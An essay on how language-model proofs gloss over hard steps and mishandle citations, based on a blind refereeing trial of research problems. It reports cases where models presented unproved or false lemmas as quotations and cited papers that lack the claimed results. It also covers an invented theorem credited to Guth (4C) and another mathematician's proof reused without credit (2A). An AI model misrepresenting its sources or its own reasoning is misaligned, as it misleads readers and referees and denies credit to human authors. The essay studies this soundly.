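# Glossed steps and missing citations in mathematical proofs written by language models

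## What a mathematical proof must explain and cite

A mathematical proof shows that a statement is true by deriving it from statements that mathematicians already accept. Until recently, people wrote nearly all proofs. Since late 2025, large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to generate text, have also produced proofs that settle open problems. In May 2026 a model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the distance 1 can occur among n points in the plane, and in July a model proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, as Boldt recounts in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026).

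Mathematicians who read proofs written by language models repeatedly report that the models explain easy steps at length but skim over the hardest one, and that they use earlier work without citing it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes both complaints in the results of a blind trial. Judging either fault fairly requires knowing what mathematicians expect of each other, because human authors also routinely leave out steps.

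### Why every written proof leaves steps out

Nesterov's *Can AI truly prove anything?* (2026) gives David Hilbert's strict definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each Aᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. Hardly anyone writes proofs this way, because they would be enormously long and a single error would invalidate the whole proof.

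Journals print proofs as prose mixed with formulas rather than as formal derivations. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes that such proofs omit trivial algebra and elementary deductions to stay readable. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) describes a standard view that a prose proof is correct if and only if it gives proper warrant that a formal derivation exists. Formal derivations are long and fragile, which raises the question of how a reader could judge whether one exists. Avigad answers that readers gain confidence in a proof by understanding it, not by checking it formally.

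Custom largely determines what an author may leave out of a proof. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the topologist William Thurston described learning this custom as a graduate student. Each field has theorems and techniques that its members accept and quote without proof, including some with no known written source. What needs explaining also depends on the audience. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture to begin to follow. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but took much longer to explain to topologists.

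A *routine step* is one that a trained reader in the field could fill in without help. A *key step* carries the new or difficult idea of the proof. A *glossed step* is a key step that the author merely asserts, calls standard or barely sketches. A *gap* is a place where the written argument does not establish what it claims, whether or not the claim is true. Omitting a routine step leaves no gap for the intended reader, who can supply it, but omitting a key step usually does.

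Euclid left gaps in proofs of true theorems. Proposition 35 of Book III of the *Elements* states that when two chords cross inside a circle, the rectangle whose sides are the two pieces of one chord has the same area as the rectangle whose sides are the two pieces of the other. Euclid treats the cases where both chords pass through the centre and where neither does, but omits the case where exactly one does. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a project to translate Euclid's proofs faithfully into code, marks 17 such gaps in Book III, with the caveat that what counts as a gap is partly subjective.

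The philosopher Don Fallis sorted gaps by how they arise, and *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) applies his scheme to modern disputes. Often the author has worked out the details and omits those that the intended audience should not need, which is usually harmless. Sometimes the author has not checked every step, and in exceptional cases nobody has. An *inferential* gap, where the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind, is always a mistake. Peter Scholze diagnosed one at Corollary 3.12 of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory. Any of these gaps can appear in a written proof as a sentence with "clearly" in it. For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and found that mathematicians often leave gaps on purpose and that refereeing limits the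 number of certain kinds of gaps.

Readers therefore rely on what they know of the author. By Thurston's account, mathematicians quickly accepted and used his major theorem on three-dimensional spaces, partly because of their experience with him and their belief in him. A new language model has no such history, and some graders have set stricter rules for it. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of graded model proofs, the models were told not to skip steps or call them trivial. If a model did so anyway, graders had to assume that it could not derive the step. A grading policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) is more lenient. It allows proofs to omit routine algebra and cite well-known theorems without proving them, and it treats an omission as critical only if the rest of the proof depends on the step and a competent reader cannot fill it in by standard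 methods. That test suits research proofs better, since most published proofs would fail under a ban on all omissions.

### A chessboard with two corners missing

Remove two diagonally opposite corners from an ordinary 8 × 8 chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each of which covers two adjacent squares, cover what remains? The philosopher Max Black posed the puzzle in 1946, and the answer is no. Both proofs below are the author's own illustrations and not the output of a model. Here is a counting version:

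> The board has 8 rows of 8 squares, so it has 8 × 8 = 64 squares. Removing two corners leaves 64 − 2 = 62 squares. A domino covers 2 squares, and dominoes do not overlap, so k dominoes cover 2k squares. A complete tiling therefore needs 2k = 62, which gives k = 31. Since 31 is a whole number, the count alone does not exclude a tiling. By a standard parity argument, however, no tiling exists.

And a colouring version:

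> Colour the squares black and white, as on a chessboard. Adjacent squares have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white square. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. But 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each, so no tiling exists.

Every calculation in the counting version is correct, but none of them helps prove the result. Removing two corners at the ends of the same edge instead also leaves 62 squares, so a tiling again needs 31 dominoes, and every line before the last stays true. Yet this board is easy to tile, with three dominoes along the shortened row and four along each of the other seven. The counting therefore can't show that the original board is impossible to tile, and the last line asserts this without an argument. The proof never considers the colours of the squares,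 so it omits the two facts it needs, that a domino always covers one square of each colour and that opposite corners have the same colour.

The phrase "a standard parity argument" is also unclear in a proof that dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Parity is the property of being odd or even, and a reader might first check the number of squares, but 62 is even, which proves nothing. Shmuel Winograd found a parity proof that uses no colours. The top row has seven squares, and horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. The same reasoning applies at each of the seven boundaries between rows, so the number of vertical dominoes is a sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. By the same argument with columns, the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total number of dominoes is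 therefore even, but covering 62 squares takes 31.

Someone who already knows either proof can quickly complete the counting version, and may reasonably call it correct but badly explained. For a beginner, it is missing the argument that proves the result.

### Support and credit

The phrase "a standard parity argument" acts as a citation but gives no reference. Citations serve two purposes. A *supporting citation* replaces an argument, because the cited work proves the claim. A *credit citation* shows whose idea, method or result the author is using. One reference often serves both purposes.

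A proof can leave a claim unsupported, even a true one, in several ways. An author may appeal to "a known result" without giving a reference. The reference may be irrelevant, or it may be a real and closely related work that does not contain the claim, which is harder to catch. For the domino puzzle, one such reference would be a proof of Ralph Gomory's theorem, published in 1973, that dominoes can always tile a chessboard that has lost two squares of *opposite* colours. A hurried reader might well accept it because it concerns the same board and dominoes, but it implies nothing about removing two squares of the same colour. Finally, the reference may have a plausible title but be invented. The grading rules of *The Open Proof Corpus* list non-existent sources among the faults to look for.

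A correct proof can still fail to credit the source of its ideas. The colouring version above does not mention Black, whose 1946 book hinted at the colouring solution. Citing Solomon Golomb for that solution would credit him with the wrong contribution, since he helped popularise the puzzle in 1954, and citing an invented paper would not help readers find the source. Few readers would mind a missing name for such a familiar puzzle, but credit matters more for a recent research idea, because mathematicians build careers on credit for results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, lists among the field's values that specific authors take credit for their results and responsibility for their correctness. It warns that models frequently fail to properly cite the human works they synthesize, and it makes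 human authors responsible for complete and accurate citations.

### Correctness, exposition and attribution

A proof is judged on three separate criteria. *Correctness* is whether the argument establishes the theorem, *exposition* is how well the proof explains the argument to a reader, and *attribution* is whether it cites the sources that deserve credit. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems, asks its reviewers to grade all three.

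Exposition is more than completeness. Avigad gives two proofs that if x and y are each a sum of two whole-number squares, then so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and 5 × 13 = 65 = 8² + 1². One proof multiplies out and rearranges:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

Anyone with school algebra can check this line, but it doesn't show where the right-hand side came from. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. The norm of such a number is N(a + bi) = a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. The norm of a product is the product of the norms, so if x = N(α) and y = N(β), then xy = N(αβ), which is again a sum of two squares. Both proofs are correct and neither has a gap, but only the one with norms shows why the theorem holds. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré making the same point, that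 most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order and not another, as well as whether each is valid.

Experts called *referees* usually judge model proofs for correctness, novelty, exposition and attribution, much as they would for a journal. A model may write a proof in response to a single request or within a *harness*, which is software that calls one or more models repeatedly, for example to draft, criticise and revise. Some models also write *formal proofs*, which are written in code that a program checks step by step. The best-known of these programs is the proof assistant Lean, whose users maintain mathlib, a large library of definitions and theorems. Lean does not accept "by a standard argument" as a step, but Boldt points out that a formal statement can differ subtly from the theorem its author meant to prove.

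### What mathematicians want from a proof

How much a glossed step matters depends partly on what proofs are for. Thurston held that mathematicians are "finding ways for *people* to understand and think about mathematics". Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem in the 1970s used a massive computation and caused controversy, which Thurston attributed to a desire for understanding rather than doubt about the theorem's truth. His own early papers on foliations, a subject in geometry, relied on background and insights that few readers shared. Students found the proofs of key theorems hard to learn, and within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Thurston blamed both this barrier and a system of credit for theorems that left newcomers little to gain.

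Thurston's essay was also a defence against Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and named his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls that he never fully published the proof in question. Thurston also does not speak for the whole profession. In *As Thurston Says*, Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor trace how often scholars quote the essay and contrast it with the very different views of equally distinguished mathematicians.

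The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), restated Thurston's view for the age of AI. Bessis distinguishes "official math", the derivation of theorems from axioms, from "secret math", the intuitions and mental techniques people use to make sense of them. For a long time the profession could reward theorems alone, because a person who solved a great problem had almost always found a new concept along the way. AI breaks that link, and Bessis argues that a proof nobody can follow adds nothing to shared mathematics even when it is correct, because it contains no idea for others to take up. Bessis imagined a laboratory producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the model Claude, announced a proof of that hypothesis in a four-page note. The accompanying formal proof ran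 to 17 million lines, as Pagel reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (2026).

The opposing view is that a correct and dependable answer has value by itself. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn replied to Thurston that mathematicians use rigorous papers to determine what is true and reliable, and that most of them lack his powers and depend on the written record. Thurston had pointed to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn answered in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the proof the following year, so the experts were right about the theorem even though, as Jaffe and Quinn had argued, the written proof had not yet established it.

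Both sides qualify their positions. Thurston granted that people sometimes need a validated result only to quote and rely on, and Bessis allows that unintelligible formal proofs may keep "significant residual value". András Juhász of Oxford, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), wants to expand public knowledge as well as understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value lies in understanding, but argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has always changed. His example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person.

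The disagreement matters less for a proof in prose than for a formal proof. A reader who wants only a result to rely on must still check the key step, and cannot do so if the author has left out the argument. The two views differ over a formal proof that comes without an explanation, because it can give a reliable answer without giving the reader the idea.

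## Which steps go missing in blind refereeing

A direct way to learn how models treat key steps is to give their proofs to specialists and ask what is missing. First Proof did this in June 2026 with its second batch of problems. Thirty referees read 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing which system had written each one, and the organisers published the proofs, the referee reports and their own decisions.

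### Ten problems, four systems

The problems came from mathematicians who had solved them in their own research but had not yet published the solutions. Each human proof was at most eight pages long. Abouzaid and colleagues wanted problems that needed a nonstandard idea, so in April they tried the candidates on several models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7. None of these models solved any of the ten problems used in the test. The organisers dropped two other candidates because models had found published results that settled them almost at once. Gilbert, who contributed a problem to a separate set for the public, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the models invented references in these early runs, which had no web access.

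Before the models wrote any proofs, the contributors also recorded what was new in their own proofs and where the difficulty lay. For several problems, these notes show which step is the key one.

System C was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which answered each problem from a single prompt asking for "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements". The other three were harnesses built by academic teams: ProofCouncil (A) from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, one from UCLA (B), and Momus (D) from Princeton. A and B ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and D ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The organisers ran everything themselves, with a limit of 24 hours and no human help. A model proof could fill 12 pages. Errors at OpenAI's end left A without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 submissions instead of 40. The Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run, so D's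 poor results are weak evidence about its base model.

The editors gave the submissions random animal names and assigned two or three specialists to each. The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June and gave most weight to correctness.

One expert, suggested by the contributor, had checked each human proof separately some weeks earlier. First Proof did not mix the human proofs in with the model proofs, so the referees knew that every proof they read came from an AI system. The trial shows what specialists found missing in model proofs, but it can't show how often they would have made the same complaints about a mathematician's draft, or whether models omit more than people do.

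### The grades

Referees graded each submission as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. A proof with an error or a gap needed minor rather than major revisions if the referee was confident that a specialist could repair it and that nobody would need to check the repair. Referees were instructed not to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations.

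| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B, UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D, Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system earned one of the top two grades. That figure combines four systems, so it does not mean that any one of them scored 70 per cent, and a grade of minor revisions does not by itself mean ready to publish, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system six or seven out of ten, because some answers were borderline. The best grade on problems 8 and 10 was major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on problem 4.

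Because of the floor at minor revisions, the grades mostly measure correctness. A glossed step lowers a proof's grade to major revisions or rejection only when it leaves a gap that the referee would not trust others to fill. Only the reports show how well the models explained the steps they did prove.

The editors reported that the systems tended to work through routine parts in meticulous detail and gloss over the hardest steps. Sometimes a proof asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments" with no justification, and sometimes it cited papers that do not contain the result. Moskowitz, in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, reports a similar remark by Nikhil Srivastava, one of the four editors. He said the referees had noticed an unusual "texture" in some answers, with abundant citations for routine steps and less detail for the most difficult parts.

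Some submissions explained routine steps in excessive detail. In submission 9B (system B's answer to problem 9), the model justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". Submission 1B contained proofs of statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, and was at times so pedantic that the referees lost the train of thought.

The editors did not count how many submissions fit their description, but their summaries of the 19 rejected submissions suggest a large minority did. In seven of these (3B, 3C, 4C, 5C, 6D, 8A and 8C), an assertion or an unsuitable citation replaces the key step. Another five are openly partial, five have a false central claim or definition, and two do not answer the question that the contributors asked. This sorting is rough, since a proof can fail in more than one way, but it shows that glossing was a common way to fail and that many rejected proofs went wrong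 more plainly.

### Weighted coins

Problem 3 shows in fairly simple mathematics what a glossed step looks like. Take some coins and give each a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1. Each coin lands heads with the same probability p, independently of the others. Let X be the total weight of the coins that land heads. On average X equals p. The problem asks for which values of p the chance that X reaches its average is always at least p, whatever the weights:

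P(X ≥ p) ≥ p.

Milojević and Sudakov, who contributed the problem, begin *On the Probability a Weighted Bernoulli Sum Exceeds Its Mean* (2026) with a single coin of weight 1. Then the sum X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it exceeds its mean with probability exactly p, and no better bound is possible.

For p between 1/3 and 1/2, three coins of weight 1/3 violate the inequality. One head gives 1/3, which is less than p, so X reaches p only if at least two coins land heads. That happens with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. At p = 0.4 this is 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. For p between 1/2 and 1, two coins of weight 1/2 violate it, since both must land heads and the probability of that is p², which is less than p. Milojević and Sudakov conjecture that the inequality holds for every p up to 1/3.

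When p is 1/4, a short argument proves it. Each coin is dropped at random into one of four boxes. A given coin lands in a given box with probability 1/4, so the total weight in any one box behaves like X. The four totals add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more. A box picked at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of holding 1/4 or more. The same argument works for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and so on. Milojević and Sudakov credit it to Alon, Emek, Feldman and Tennenholtz.

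Other fractions are harder. For p = 2/9, we drop each coin at random into one of nine boxes, then pick two boxes at random. Each coin is in one of the two with probability 2/9, so their combined weight again has the same distribution as X. Subtracting 1/9 from each box's total gives nine numbers that add up to 0, and the two chosen boxes weigh at least 2/9 together exactly when their numbers have a sum of at least 0. The inequality follows if at least 8 of the 36 pairs of boxes have such a sum, because 8/36 = 2/9.

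In the 1980s Manickam, Miklós and Singhi conjectured that if n numbers add up to 0 and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of the ways to choose k of the numbers give a sum of at least 0. The box argument needs this for p = k/n, so the conjecture implies the coin inequality for all p up to 1/4. Before the test, Milojević and Sudakov wrote that spotting this link was the main novelty of their proof and mattered more than the boxes. In June 2026 the conjecture was still open. Alexey Pokrovskiy had proved it only when n is at least 10⁴⁶ times k, which gave the contributors the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Fan and Chen (2026) proved the whole conjecture in November in *A proof of the Manickam-Miklós-Singhi conjecture*, which extends the range to 1/4.

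None of the four systems found the link. In submission 3C, ChatGPT claimed the inequality for every p up to 1/3, far more than the contributors could prove, and derived it from two lemmas. Lemma 1 compares coins of unequal weight with coins of equal weight, and Lemma 2 estimates the chance when all the weights are equal. The derivation from the lemmas was straightforward and looked right to the referees. The problem is hard because the weights can be unequal, so nearly all of the difficulty is in Lemma 1. ChatGPT credited both lemmas to published sources, but the sources contain neither, and ChatGPT did not explain how the lemmas would follow from them.

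The referees noticed a more serious problem with Lemma 1, which the model had presented as a quotation from the literature. If one of its strict inequalities is relaxed, the lemma gives a form of an open conjecture by Endre Csóka. In *Limit theory of discrete mathematics problems* (2015), Csóka studied a limiting version of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi problem and conjectured that the extreme cases always consist of one, two, three or five equal coefficients, with all others zero. The referees thought this was probably at least as hard as the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture.

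Submission 3B followed almost the same plan. It gave correct counterexamples for the values of p where the inequality fails and proved the easy cases p = 1/2 and p = 1. It then relied on a comparison lemma and an estimate for equal weights, presenting both as consequences of cited work that does not seem to contain them. Here the referees built an explicit counterexample to the comparison lemma, so the lemma was false as well as unsupported. The UCLA harness's run on the problem cost $637 and ChatGPT's cost $16. Since both ran on GPT-5.5 Pro, the two failures are closer to one observation than to two. The same caution applies to the whole trial, because three of the four systems shared a base model.

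ProofCouncil, also built on GPT-5.5 Pro, claimed less in Submission 3A, which passed with all three referees recommending minor revisions. It proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, by an argument that the referees considered new, for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. One of these values, 2/7, lies above the range that Fan and Chen's theorem covers. The model had also arrived at a version of the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture without recognising it.

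### Steps that the models had not proved

Problem 8 concerns matroids, structures that abstract linear independence. The problem is to determine whether a certain order-reversing symmetry extends from a matroid to a larger space of geometric objects. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed the problem, divided the work in advance into recognizing that the answer is yes, constructing the map, and verifying that the map sends the objects where it should. They gave an advanced AI system a 60 to 70 per cent chance of getting through the construction and a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a clear and correct verification.

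Submission 8C, by ChatGPT, was mostly clear, but it covered easy material at length and gave the crucial argument only one vague paragraph. That paragraph relied on standard arguments, which the referees found insufficient, and cited several important works in the field that have no bearing on the claim. The familiar titles might well reassure a reader from a neighbouring field. All the referees rejected the submission.

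The weak point in 8A was a claim that one equation describes a valid nested family of the objects. This appears to be the kind of verification that Payne and Wang had expected to cause trouble. ProofCouncil's proof treated the claim as a known result and cited two references, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, spent a lot of time trying to prove it, and concluded that a proof would take substantial work. They debated whether the submission deserved major revisions before the editors rejected it.

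A cited result can also differ from what the proof needs by a single word. Problem 5 describes a quantity that spreads out like heat along a rod while random noise disturbs it everywhere and a sharp push acts wherever its value is zero. The question is whether the system can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium (an invariant measure). In 5C, ChatGPT proved correctly that an equilibrium exists, which is the easier half. To show that there is only one, it needed a certain property to hold from *every* starting state, which it flagged as the "key point". The result it cited gives the property only from *almost* every starting state. The exceptions have probability zero under the first equilibrium, but a second equilibrium could be concentrated entirely on them, and the proof had to rule that out. The editors remarked that a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate.

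5A, ProofCouncil's answer to the same problem, is the clearest counterexample to the pattern. The contributors had explained that several classical methods seem unsuited to this equation because the push at zero is too irregular. One of these methods uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with the same process after a drift is added. ProofCouncil's Lemma 1 controls the push with the stochastic sewing lemma, and this estimate makes a classical proof through Girsanov's theorem work. The contributors had also used a sewing lemma, but in a different way, and 5A proves a somewhat stronger intermediate result than they did. All three referees rated 5A essentially flawless. Their suggestions were about exposition, for example to say that Lemma 1 is important before proving it. This case shows that a harness around GPT-5.5 Pro could argue a hard step in full when it had found an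 argument, though a single case does not overturn the editors' observation.

In 4C, ChatGPT invented the missing step. Larry Guth's problem is to determine how the sizes of two four-dimensional boxes must compare if a map can wrap one over the other without enlarging any area. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially equivalent to the problem, attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of a real paper by Guth, and deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such statement. The theorem is true, since Guth had proved what he asked for, so a reader who only checked whether the conclusion was plausible would have found nothing wrong. All three referees caught the invention.

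Momus made a related move in 2D, where it appealed to Richard Schwartz's published theorem about paper Möbius bands. Schwartz had worded the problem so that his theorem would not apply directly. The theorem is about maps that preserve lengths, but the maps in the problem stretch and shrink the surface.

Such a proof can come close to passing, as submission 10C did. The problem is about von Neumann algebras, which are algebras of operators, and its solution adapts an argument that experts already knew for groups. The contributors had warned that such an argument does not always work for von Neumann algebras. ChatGPT's plan was sound, but for the main technical result it only cited a paper and gave no hint of how to apply it. One referee wrote that the approach works but "is by no means obvious or routine". All three referees recommended major revisions because the plan could be saved. The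 editors rejected 8A, which had a similar gap, so the choice between major revisions and rejection depends a good deal on how confident referees are that somebody could complete the proof.

Submission 6D had no fancy citations. Momus listed definitions, did some preliminary calculations and solved an easy case. The referees found no mathematical errors until the end, where Momus completed the proof with an unjustified claim.

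Some answers state openly that the key step is missing. The UCLA harness's answer to 5B lists conditions that would imply a single equilibrium and states that none of them has been verified. ProofCouncil's answer to 4A makes real progress on Guth's problem and states that the result is not proved. It reduces the problem to an inequality but gives no reason to believe the inequality. These answers also fail, but the reader can see where the proof stops. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) quotes Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team, who said that the systems sometimes lacked "one more critical and unexpected idea" and sometimes had the right approach but didn't manage to carry through the details.

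Some of the unproved steps in these submissions are true and others are false. The comparison lemma in 3B is false, the claim in 8A is probably true, and the invented theorem in 4C is true. They look much alike because each is stated confidently with a reference beside it. A referee who checks the reference will quickly find the fault in 4C, but to find the one in 5C, the referee has to read the cited result closely enough to notice the word "almost".

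### Steps that the models had proved but not explained

The contributors had spent four to five months on problem 6, a statement about trees with whole numbers attached to their vertices. Two systems proved it, and the editors judged both proofs essentially flawless. ChatGPT's proof, 6C, followed the same general strategy as the human proof but, in one referee's phrase, "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". Another referee found that every claim was true and could be justified by looking back a little in the text. The technical arguments in the UCLA harness's proof, 6B, were so interleaved and unmotivated that a referee found the proof quite difficult to check line by line. A colleague compared the writing to a stream of consciousness.

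These complaints are about exposition. The argument in 6C is complete, whereas a specialist would have to find significant new arguments to finish 10C. It is easy to group the two together because both leave the reader without the idea of the proof. The referees judged only the finished text, so we cannot tell from their reports whether a system had worked out an argument and then left it out.

A proof's overview can be wrong even when the proof is right. Midway through 1A, ProofCouncil described its strategy for the rest of the argument in a way that one referee thought was misleading at best and possibly false. The proof did not depend on this description, and its details were correct. In 9A, the same system called several results "standard" although they come from recent papers. The bibliography listed those papers, but the text never cited them, so the referees had to find the support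 themselves. The models also failed to credit other recent work.

Problem 7, the only one that all four systems solved, is to determine whether a certain space, assembled from diagrams of crossing arcs, can always be shrunk to a point. The answer is no, and each system gave a counterexample. The referees still saw a mild form of the pattern. All four proofs explained standard facts at greater length than the field requires, but left out some less standard arguments that the same level of detail called for. None had a figure, which a topologist would expect. ChatGPT's proof, 7C, was among the best written, but the framework for computing the space's homology, a count of its holes of each dimension, was never stated. One referee had to infer the framework from a single use of the word "cellular". The UCLA harness relied on the word "admissible" throughout 7B without defining it.

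The editors graded 7C essentially flawless and 7B in need of minor revisions, although both are correct. They also graded 6B essentially flawless, despite the referees' criticisms of its exposition. The grades are thus a poor guide to how well a correct proof is explained, and First Proof graded exposition separately in its October trial. Poor exposition also slowed the referees in June. Moskowitz reports that some correct answers were so strange or clunky that a mathematician took hours to decipher them, and Mohammed Abouzaid named the difficulty of checking the solutions as one of the batch's main findings.

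## Missing and wrong citations in the June 2026 proofs

Bad citations could not lower a correct proof's grade below minor revisions, so a proof could use another mathematician's work without credit and still pass, and several did. Even two of the five proofs graded essentially flawless, 5A and 6C, lacked a citation that the referees thought necessary.

### How often the referees flagged a citation

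The editors sorted the referees' complaints into two kinds. A citation is *missing* if the proof should have cited a relevant work and did not. It is *incorrect* if the proof gives a reference that is wrong, does not support the claim or does not exist. This is how many submissions from each system had such faults:

| System | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | None flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
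| A, ProofCouncil | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B, UCLA harness | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| D, Momus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| All | 11 | 8 | 4 | 16 |

The referees flagged citation problems in 23 of the 39 proofs, and the true number is probably a little higher. The editors' table has no mark for 4C, although ChatGPT invented a theorem there and credited it to Guth. It also has none for 7B, which cites a textbook by Allen Hatcher in a way that implies he discovered a well-known theorem about homology. Momus looks best in the table mainly because nine of its ten proofs failed, and a proof that goes wrong early has less to cite.

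Missing and incorrect citations tend to occur in different proofs. Of the 17 proofs that earned one of the top two grades, 11 have a citation fault. Ten of those lack a needed citation, and three contain an incorrect one. Of the other 22 proofs, 12 have a citation fault, and nine of those contain an incorrect citation. The grading explains part of this difference, since a false reference at the key step is a reason to reject a proof, whereas failing to credit earlier work leaves the argument intact. Still, uncredited work is the usual citation fault in the proofs that other mathematicians would most want to use.

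All four submissions on problem 7 were correct, and none was marked for a citation fault. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed the problem, had described its central definition as completely new, so there was perhaps little earlier work to cite. On the other problems, 11 of the 13 proofs with a top grade had a citation fault.

### Schwartz's theorem on paper Möbius bands

A paper Möbius band is a strip of paper of width 1 and length λ, given an odd number of twists and joined at its short ends. Schwartz (2024), in the elementary account *The Optimal Paper Moebius Band*, asks how small λ can be. The band is easy to make from a long strip, but the ends of a strip that is too short can't be joined. One folding pattern makes a triangular band from a strip with λ = √3, about 1.73. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Twisted Mathematics of Richard Schwartz and Möbius Bands* (2026), papers had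 described this pattern since as early as 1930, but nobody could prove that a shorter strip was impossible.

Schwartz (2025), in *The optimal paper Moebius band*, proved that a smooth paper band that does not pass through itself must have λ greater than √3, as Benjamin Halpern and Charles Weaver had conjectured in 1977. He had worked on the problem off and on for about four years. According to the Simons Foundation, for three of those years he wrongly assumed that cutting the band open along a certain line gives a parallelogram. Then he cut up a paper model and got a trapezoid, and he had the proof within days of redoing the calculation.

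The hard part of Schwartz's argument is finding two straight segments, T and B, that each cross the band from edge to edge. In space they must be perpendicular and lie in one plane without crossing, like the two strokes of a letter T. He calls this arrangement a T-pattern. He had met the idea in a problem about finding squares on curves. In that problem, he told The Brown Daily Herald (2023), a T-pattern is a "special arrangement of four points on a loop".

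Once he has the two segments, the rest needs only school geometry. Suppose the ends of T are a distance t apart along the strip. Since the strip has width 1, T has length √(1 + t²). Cutting along T opens the band into a trapezoid whose parallel sides have lengths λ − t and λ + t. In space, each of these sides runs from one end of T to the other through one end of B.

Name the segments so that B lies entirely on one side of the line through T. The trapezoid side that passes through the nearer end of B is at least as long as T. The farther end of B is at least a distance 1 from the line through T, because B crosses a strip of width 1. A path between the ends of T that makes this detour has length at least √(5 + t²). If we count t as negative when the longer side is the one through the nearer end, both cases give

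λ − t ≥ √(1 + t²) and λ + t ≥ √(5 + t²).

So λ is at least t + √(1 + t²) and at least √(5 + t²) − t. The first bound rises as t grows and the second falls. They meet at t = 1/√3, where both equal √3, so λ is at least √3 for every t.

### How the systems used his proof

For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface that stretches. He divided the strip into triangles whose corners lie on its two long edges. The map into space must shorten each triangle's side along an edge of the strip and lengthen its other two sides. The problem was to prove that √3 is still the exact limit, which requires both a lower bound and a construction that comes as close to √3 as desired.

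Schwartz's published theorem does not apply to such maps, but its argument carries over. The argument requires that, in space, T and B are at least as long as on the flat strip and the strip's edges are no longer. Before the test, Schwartz wrote that a system would have to either find its own proof or recognise his paper as relevant, understand it and translate it to the new kind of map. He thought a good graduate student who knew his solution could do this fairly quickly, while someone who did not know it might need years. He said he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct proof that did not resemble his own.

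All four submissions followed the outline of his paper, and three of them (2A, 2B and 2C) were correct. These three systems managed the translation that Schwartz described, which takes some understanding of the proof, but they did not identify it as a translation.

ProofCouncil's proof, 2A, adapts Schwartz's paper line by line in places, with the same terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and the same labels B, T, D and H, but never cites it. Both referees objected, and the editors remarked that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper from a human author at once. The second half of the submission contains a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees and, once they had disentangled it, impressed them. A reader who did not know Schwartz's paper would have credited ProofCouncil with both halves.

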